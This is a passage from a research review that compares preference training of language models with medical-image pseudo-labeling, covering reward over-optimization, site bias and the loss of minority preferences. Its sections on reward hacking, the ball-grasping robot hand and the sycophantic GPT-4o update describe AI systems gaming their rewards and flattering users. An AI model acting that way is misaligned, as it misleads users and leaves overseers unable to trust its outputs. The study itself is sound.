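With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead. Pace and colleagues describe this as self-training with an empty labeled set, where a prompted large language model supplies the pseudo-labels.

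Leading laboratories now combine several kinds of training signal. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes both verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers that score code, logic and instruction following, other models that verify science and mathematics answers, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks with no checkable answer.

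*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in replacing people. Its developers use rules and test cases where they can. For other tasks, the model being trained grades responses against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still uses human comparisons. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't break down the training signals.

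The comparison with pseudo-labeling applies to only part of current training. Some training scores code by running it against tests, and those scores are more like laboratory results than a teacher model's guesses, although tests can be incomplete.

### Matching the parts

As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, preference training samples so many responses that collecting human feedback on them in real time would cost too much. The reward model scores them instead, so it corresponds to the teacher in pseudo-labeling. The table shows how the other parts correspond.

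| Medical imaging | Preference training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Images with expert labels | Pairs of responses that people compared | Close, but a comparison gives only a ranking, and both responses may be bad |
| Teacher | Reward model or AI judge | Close |
| Student | Language model | Loose: a student learns to predict labels, a language model to write responses that score well |
| Hospital or scanner | The people who compared, the topics, and the model that wrote the responses | Loose: several sources of shift take the place of one |
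| Rare disease or small organ | Uncommon answers and minority preferences | Loose: there is often no fixed list of classes |
| Pseudo-labels refreshed at every update | Scores from a judge that changes during training | Close if the language model is its own judge, otherwise loose |
| Test at the training hospital | Accuracy on held-out comparisons of the starting model's responses | Close |

A standard reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, like Noisy Student's teacher, but it scores new responses at every step, so it matches neither schedule in the tissue experiments. The tissue images stayed the same, so we can't tell from Noisy Student's success whether a fixed reward model is safe when the responses keep changing.

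### Pseudo-labels for reward models

The closest match to the imaging studies is a reward model that trains on its own pseudo-labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on a small part of a preference dataset. They then used it to predict the preferred response in the remaining pairs, kept the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, and trained the model on these together with the human-labeled part. PairRM was already a reward model, so they skipped the first step and used only unlabeled pairs from another dataset.

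The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories. "Chat Hard" is one of the four.

| Reward model | Average before | Average after three rounds | Average with all labels | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 1/16 labeled | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B, 1/4 labeled | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
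| PairRM | 58.0 | 70.1 | – | 53.3 | 43.0 |

The pseudo-labels gave Llama3-8B 88% of the gain that real labels would have given, and Gemma-2B 76%. These percentages use the benefit ratio that Zhu and colleagues defined for groups of patients. For both models, the labeled and unlabeled pairs came from the same mixture of datasets, so there was no deliberate shift between labeled and unlabeled data.

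PairRM's average score rose even though its score on Chat Hard fell by ten points. The entire gain came from safety comparisons, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. He et al. attribute the trade-off in small models to length, because the ordinary chat category favors long responses and Chat Hard favors short ones. Similarly, a model could have a good average on the abdominal scans and still miss an organ.

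Pace and colleagues choose their pseudo-labeled pairs differently, sampling 64 responses to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst according to a first reward model. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, compared with the gain of about 1% they cite from doubling the human data. The gains were larger when the first reward model was better.

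They also prove that if the first model's predicted probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the chance that the chosen pair has the right order approaches at least 1 − 2ε as the number of samples grows. With ε at 0.1, that is 80%. But the condition must hold for every possible pair, and a large sample is more likely to include an odd response that the reward model badly overrates.

### Responses that the reward model overrates

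Preference training makes such responses more likely, which is its most important difference from pseudo-labeling scans. A language model changes its own output in response to the scores, whereas a scanner doesn't produce more of the images that a classifier gets wrong. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats distribution shift as a central concern in this kind of training.

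*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model also counts a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response therefore has the highest score. Suppose, with invented starting probabilities, that the model initially writes them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. The formula for the ideal solution then gives these results:

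| Penalty β | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 14% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.002 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward model's average score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls, a pattern called reward over-optimization. A test on the starting model's responses would hardly reveal the problem, because the overrated response makes up only 1% of them.

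Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

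The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and is back to its starting level at a / b. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the parentheses. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons also helped. The penalty β gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings.

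Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

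In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using rewards from an AI grader that checked each response against a list of criteria. Three stronger models formed a reference panel. On the starting model's responses, a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

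As training with the weak grader went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end, with a score of 0.316.

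The panel's judgments are, in the team's words, "not ground truth," and even the strong grader didn't ensure better answers overall. When strong models judged the responses without the criteria, they preferred those from the model before this training, which were less complete but more concise and more often factually correct. The criteria mostly rewarded including content, so a better grader could apply them more accurately without correcting their omissions.

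OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in released models. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to fine-tune a later model.

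An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and picking the highest-scoring response does no harm. The damage depends on which responses the reward model overrates and whether training can make those responses common.

### Ground truth, pretraining and fresh labels

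A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but no later test can settle which of two condolence letters is better. Developers therefore find it harder to spot a reward model's mistakes. People may also choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiment can't capture this problem, because it treats the gold model's scores as true. The difference from medicine is a matter of degree, since experts also draw tumor outlines by eye and sometimes disagree.

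Random disagreement may do less damage than shared mistakes, as with pseudo-labels. In one test, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and quality still improved with more comparisons, much as it had without the noise. The test did not include a shared error, such as most annotators preferring confident but wrong answers.

Broad pretraining may make preference training safer. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a wide range of text, so a new kind of response may differ less from its training data than a framed X-ray did from the training data of a small image network. Llama3-8B, for example, gained more from pseudo-labels than Gemma-2B did, despite starting with fewer human labels. But it is uncertain how much protection pretraining gives, if any, because the two models also differ in size, and medical foundation models still encode information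 about the hospital where an image was taken.

A more practical advantage is that developers can pay people to compare the language model's current responses, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons. A hospital can label new scans too, but it needs specialists to do so. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains in later rounds.

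Collecting more comparisons also has diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The best achievable gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of divergence from the starting model grows only with log M. However, all these comparisons used responses from the starting model, so labels on the optimized model's responses could help more.

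### Three grades of evidence

The evidence that a failure seen in medical images also affects preference-trained language models falls into three grades:

- Shown directly: researchers have observed the failure in preference training itself, including training with AI feedback. Reward over-optimization belongs here, although most of the measurements use a stronger model in place of people.
- Shown for a related method: the failure has appeared in a language or reward model under a different kind of training or test. PairRM's loss on Chat Hard is an example, because He and colleagues measured it in the reward model and did not go on to train a language model with it.
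- Analogy only: the failure has appeared in images, and there is a plausible way for it to occur in language models, but no experiment has shown it there. A claim that language models lose uncommon answers would have this grade if its only support were the missing adrenal glands.

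## Site bias: cues that belong to the data source

A model that reads chest X-rays can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Preference data also come from particular places, such as a public voting website, a company's crowdworkers or a Reddit forum. A reward model has site bias if it relies on a cue that reveals the raters, the platform or the source of the prompts, and the cue predicts the preferred response there but not elsewhere. Length and flattery can also mislead a reward model, but if raters everywhere like them, they are general shortcuts that testing on new raters would not expose.

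When two responses come from the same source, as they usually do, the source affects their comparison only if it changes how the reward model scores a difference between them. Only the gap between their scores counts, so a model that added three points to every response to a Reddit post would still rank them the same way.

Suppose Reddit users choose the response with a joke 60% of the time and crowdworkers choose it 40% of the time. A reward model that trains equally on both groups but can't tell them apart does best by predicting 50%, for an average cross-entropy of 0.693. A model that recognizes Reddit posts can predict 60% for Reddit users and 40% for crowdworkers, which lowers the loss to 0.673. Training therefore favors recognizing the source, although a third group may choose jokes at a different rate from either.

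### Length, formatting and agreement

Early studies of bias in reward models focused on general shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues found that response length correlated with people's choices, and Sharma and colleagues found that preference models often favored responses that agreed with the user over correct ones.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and reward models and language-model judges compared the same kind of pairs. The models chose the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

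The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs for structure, so people mostly shared that preference. They differed in more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response had it. Training may have turned a slight preference in one dataset into a strong rule that new raters didn't share. This could be site bias, but the prompts and responses had changed along with the raters.

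The length bias has reversed in some newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school math problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words, and padded versions of them averaged 477. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models penalize longer math answers.

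Length bias also depends on the source of the data. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length was a stronger cue in Reddit votes than in crowdworkers' ratings. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some preference for length is justified, because a longer answer can contain more information.

To measure reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favored the wrong answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared rewards for 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each prompt. For many prompts, the agreeing responses received higher rewards on average. The share of such prompts was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model, so the bias is more likely to be a general shortcut than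 a habit of one group of raters.

### Preferences that change with the source

However, the strength of the preference for agreement depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

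| Dataset | Who compared the responses | Agreed more | Agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties explain part of the small gap in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. On invalid moral claims, though, Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored responses that endorsed the user's bad moral reasoning, while a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could learn to endorse it.

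This difference may come from the responses as well as the raters. One language model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote all the candidate responses in Community Alignment, while the two responses in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such differences without choosing the features in advance. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a small network to express the difference through a few features. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

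Raters in all the datasets tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences depended on the dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena but was the strongest negative feature in PRISM, a dataset about contested and value-laden topics. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that raters in two other datasets favored politeness, while Chatbot Arena voters did not.

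Refusing a request had the largest effect on Chatbot Arena, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on this data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier. It scored 8.9% on safety, where guessing would score 25%. After the team reversed the labels on 1,000 of the comparisons that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks.

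The team changed the labels and measured the effect, so this is strong evidence that a reward model can learn from one data source a rule that fails on others. But it doesn't show that the model learned to detect Chatbot Arena data, since refusals occur in many datasets. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which is an error, the votes also expressed a real preference, even if an unsafe one.

The writing style of the model that produced a response is closer to a scanner's signature. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, compared with the other nine, and checked whether this relative likelihood correlated with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. The test did not establish whether those styles predicted people's choices only in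 the training data.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Reward models lose accuracy when the dataset changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. HelpSteer3 contains graded human preferences, UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings, and Anthropic Helpful is part of HH-RLHF. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

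| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 got 61.0% of the Anthropic comparisons right, almost 12 points fewer than the model trained on Anthropic's own data. Across all dataset pairs and two model families, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. Le and colleagues also trained models on pseudo-labels from a smaller teacher. With the standard method, this lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points on average, so changing the dataset had a larger effect than using pseudo-labels.

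Reward models sometimes scored higher when they were trained on data from a different source than the test data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while models trained on two other safety datasets scored 92.6% and 96.5%. This would be surprising if reward models mainly learned cues that worked only at their own source.

The datasets also differ in too many ways for the results to show what caused a loss, as Le and colleagues note. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 for Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts and rating instructions differ too.

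Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, went on to fine-tune three open language models on the better response in each comparison and then apply direct preference optimization. A language-model judge compared the models' responses with reference answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The models improved steadily with more HelpSteer3 data. Training on Reddit votes made all three worse than they were before fine-tuning, and restricting the forums and requiring larger vote margins did not close the gap with HelpSteer3.

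Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit votes reward visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness, which would fit site bias. But the models also learned to imitate forum comments, and the judge may have scored them lower for that style. Models trained on Anthropic's data did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts also came from Anthropic.

### The same preferences in other languages

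Translation is a cleaner test because it changes the text but keeps the original votes. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on English Reddit comparisons and tested it on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The model was right 62.1% of the time.

They then added unlabeled text in the target language and used a method similar to DANN to make the network's features for the two languages look alike. Accuracy rose to 66.1%, about the same as with labels in the target language. DANN itself had lowered accuracy on the tissue slides. One possible reason is that every comparison contains one preferred and one rejected response, so the two sets of text had the same balance of preferred and rejected responses, whereas the class balance of the tissue patches differed between sets.

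More varied training data also helps. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on English led on an English benchmark but did worse on multilingual ones, and that multilingual training narrowed the gap. In *CroCo* (2026), a recent Skywork reward model outperformed the earlier baselines on a multilingual version of RewardBench.

These benchmarks compare responses within one language, so they can't detect a reward model that gives every response in a particular language a higher score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) looks for such shifts by scoring the same content in 23 languages. These shifts could matter when a developer ranks responses in different languages or filters a mixed-language dataset by score.

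### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

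The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check." Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. That trial relied on the same kind of immediate reaction as the new training signal, so it was unlikely to catch responses that pleased users but served them badly. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

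The mistake doesn't fit the definition of site bias, although it resembles testing a medical model only at its training hospital. OpenAI gives no evidence that agreement predicted approval only among ChatGPT users, and crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena voters also tended to prefer agreement. The new feedback more likely strengthened a general shortcut, though it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

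### Whether more varied data dilutes the cues

The strongest objection to worrying about site bias is that leading developers train on more than one dataset. If raters prefer jokes in one source and reject them in another, a model trained on a large mixture should learn that jokes matter little. Pretraining on varied text should also give the model better features to rely on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supports part of this argument and reports that carefully verified preference data improved reward models on every benchmark tested.

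Fein and colleagues tested three of these Skywork models. The best one favored a user's wrong answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the older model, so newer models can be much less prone to this shortcut. But the average correlation between reward and writing style was about the same, at 0.09 to 0.12 for the Skywork models and 0.10 for the older one. Better data and pretraining had not reduced this style bias, which is the one that most resembles a scanner's signature.

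The results of Le and colleagues also suggest that pretraining offers only partial protection. They tried to keep a reward model's internal features close to those of the pretrained model. This reduced the average performance drop caused by using a teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the 5.2-point drop from changing datasets had appeared even with the original labels. They trained each model on a single dataset, so they didn't test whether a mixture would help.

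Mixing data sources can also hurt performance. When Banerjee and colleagues combined human and synthetic comparisons, the mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. On summarization, Llama models trained on mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while those trained on the best human data won 59% and those trained on the best synthetic data won 72%. The models were small, and the experiment did not mix several human sources.

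In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 leading reward models on prompts written so that only one of several responses suited the user's preference. The best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. Current reward models evidently adapt poorly to differing preferences, but cues from the data source may not be the reason.

Using a variety of sources weakens a cue only if the reward model applies one rule to all the data. As the joke example shows, when a model can recognize the source, training favors learning a separate rule for each. Adding sources might even make this easier, unless there are so many that a common rule works better. None of these studies tests whether adding sources leads to separate rules or a common one.

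### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test for site bias, researchers would need to change the raters while keeping the prompts and responses the same. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Train a reward model on equal numbers of comparisons from several sources, and record its internal features for responses it hasn't trained on.
2. Train a classifier to predict the source from those features. If it does no better than chance, the features contain no source information that it can find.
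3. Remove the information that the classifier uses.
4. Recruit a new group of raters to compare unused pairs of responses from the same sources. Measure the reward model's accuracy on their choices, and on the original raters' choices, before and after the removal.
5. Repeat the test after removing random information instead, to check that any change isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

For the third step, Fein and colleagues provide a simple tool. With two sources, researchers subtract the average features of one from those of the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then replace each response's features h with

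h − (p · h)p

If p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then p · h is 3 and the new features are (3.2, −2.4). Their dot product with p is zero, so they no longer vary along p.

If accuracy rises for the new raters and falls for the original ones, the model probably relied on site cues. If it falls for both, removing those cues also destroyed useful information. If it changes for neither group, the model may encode the source without using it, as a medical model can.

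The simple tool worked well for length. In the older model, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, and average accuracy across the five models fell by less than a point. It failed for agreement, because it could not reduce the preference for wrong suggestions without trade-offs such as weakening the preference for correct ones. It could also miss a rule such as "reward jokes on Reddit" if the network applies the rule before the final features. A null result would therefore call for a stronger method, such as the training that Wu and Choudhury used. Their study is the closest existing version of this experiment, but it changed the language rather than the raters.

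The new group would need to be large. At an accuracy of 65%, 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.5 points, and 10,000 give about 0.5. Researchers should also record who the raters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) warns that pooling feedback without this context can make the views of particular people look universal. If the new raters want different things, lower accuracy doesn't prove that the model relied on a false cue. Some questions with verifiable answers would help to distinguish a false cue from a difference in preferences.

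Until someone runs such an experiment, the grade depends on the claim. Researchers have directly shown that a reward signal favoring agreement can make a language model sycophantic, but that is a general shortcut, not one specific to a data source. The evidence that a rule learned from one source can fail elsewhere gets the middle grade, because the reward model in the clearest case, trained on Chatbot Arena, was not used to train a language model. Site bias in the strict sense, where a reward model recognizes a group of raters and relies on that information, is still only an analogy.

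## Rare-class erosion: minority preferences and uncommon answers

Preference training can remove an answer that a fifth of the raters prefer, even when the reward model measures their share exactly. The outcome resembles the abdominal scans, where models stopped outlining the adrenal glands, but the cause is different. In the threshold example for small organs, most rare cases never received a pseudo-label. In preference training, the votes for the less popular answer stay in the data, and the answer disappears later, when the language model learns to write whatever scores highest.

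Training could also make a model less likely to give uncommon answers that nobody dislikes, such as an unusual joke, and less skilled at rare prompts or in less common languages. The evidence on languages is by far the weakest.

### What happens to a 20% minority

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to a prompt and 20% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these votes best when A scores ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, more than B. It can't tell whether the raters form two groups with firm opinions or each choose A four times out of five. The ideal solution given earlier then implies

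odds of A after training = odds of A before training × 4^(1/β)

where β is again the penalty weight. The table shows how often the trained model would write B.

| Penalty β | B was 50% before training | B was 10% | B was 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 260,000 |

With equal starting probabilities and β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.5 the split becomes about 94/6, and with β at 0.1 the model almost never writes B. Collecting more votes would not help, because the reward model already captures the raters' split correctly.

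Researchers disagree about why minority preferences are lost. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call their near-total loss "preference collapse" and trace it to the penalty, which passes on the starting model's bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The table shows both effects, with the starting model's influence in the top row and the result of weakening the penalty in the first column.

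In two small language models, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model usually gave one of two responses a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are part of the reason. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. But many different texts can express the same opinion, so a low probability for one of them doesn't mean that the opinion is rare.

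Real training also stops short of the ideal solution. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a β of 0.05, at which the formula would turn even a 60/40 split into odds of about 3,300 to 1. When they raised β, the model's responses to a given prompt became less varied, even though the stronger pull toward the more varied starting model should have made them more varied. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the pressure better than its size.

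### Asking for the other answer

A model that nearly always writes A might still write B on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. The team trained models to favor one side on 1,417 questions and tested them on 1,536 others, including questions about work and family, two topics absent from training. They did this for both sides of six value dimensions, using supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) on three language models and preference training on two of them.

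With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. As training continued, they began to choose it even when the prompt asked for the other side. Preference training had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty made the models harder to steer.

In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer expressed the requested view. The team then trained the final Llama-3.1 models on that identification alone. Success at both identifying and following the opposing view rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. A developer may therefore be able to keep a narrow default without giving up the alternatives.

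The two tasks used similar wording, so some of the recovery may just be transfer from one prompt to the other. Some models could still argue for a view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from two options. The main runs used training data that always favored one side, which is more extreme than an 80/20 split.

### When one group of raters is larger

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the minority. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred movie reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews but ignored the preference for short ones.

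In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes. The table shows, as percentages, how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to its starting version.

| Ratio of group A to group B | Reward accuracy, A | Reward accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
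|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |

Most of the drop in reward accuracy had already occurred when group B made up a third of the raters. A win rate below 50% means training left the group worse off, as a negative benefit ratio does for a group of patients. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. But in two other pairs of groups, the smaller group's win rate also fell to 45–46% at a ratio of 10:1.

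The team's remedy gives each group its own reward model, without knowing in advance who belongs to which group:

1. Start with two reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that better predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Train the language model, at each step, to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worse.

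By the fourth round, the procedure had assigned every rater to the correct group, and the resulting language model had win rates of 57.5% for group A and 60.0% for group B. The remedy seems to have used groups of equal size, so these results should be compared with the 1:1 row, where group B's win rate was 52.0%. On the other two pairs of groups, the gains over a 1:1 mixture were at most three points. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and a very small group with extreme tastes could steer the training.

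The erosion of minority preferences gets the grade "shown directly," although all of these experiments used software or a fixed rule instead of human raters.

Newer datasets make it easier to repeat the test with people. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier, includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, also points out that a minority view can be lost before anyone rates the responses. Language models tend to write similar candidate responses, and people can't choose a view that none of them expresses, so Community Alignment uses deliberately varied candidates. *PLURAL* (2026) adds about 18,000 rows of preference data each for India and Brazil and criticizes the older PRISM dataset for leaning heavily toward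 Western countries.

### Changing the objective

Another group of remedies keeps a single reward model and changes what the language model maximizes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the usual penalty does two jobs. It rewards variety, and it rewards text that the starting model considers likely. If variety has weight a and likelihood under the starting model has weight b, the ideal solution becomes

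π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(b/a) × exp(r(x, y) / a)

Suppose the starting model writes B 10% of the time. If the weights a and b are both 1, B falls to 2.7%, as in the table. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, B rises to about 17%, close to the 20% of raters who prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues in effect set b to zero, which reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. But the pull toward the starting model also keeps the text readable. Without it, OPT-1.3B, one of their two models, produced near-nonsense, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step) of over 2,300 instead of about 7. They therefore removed the pull only for responses that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, so much of the mismatch remained.

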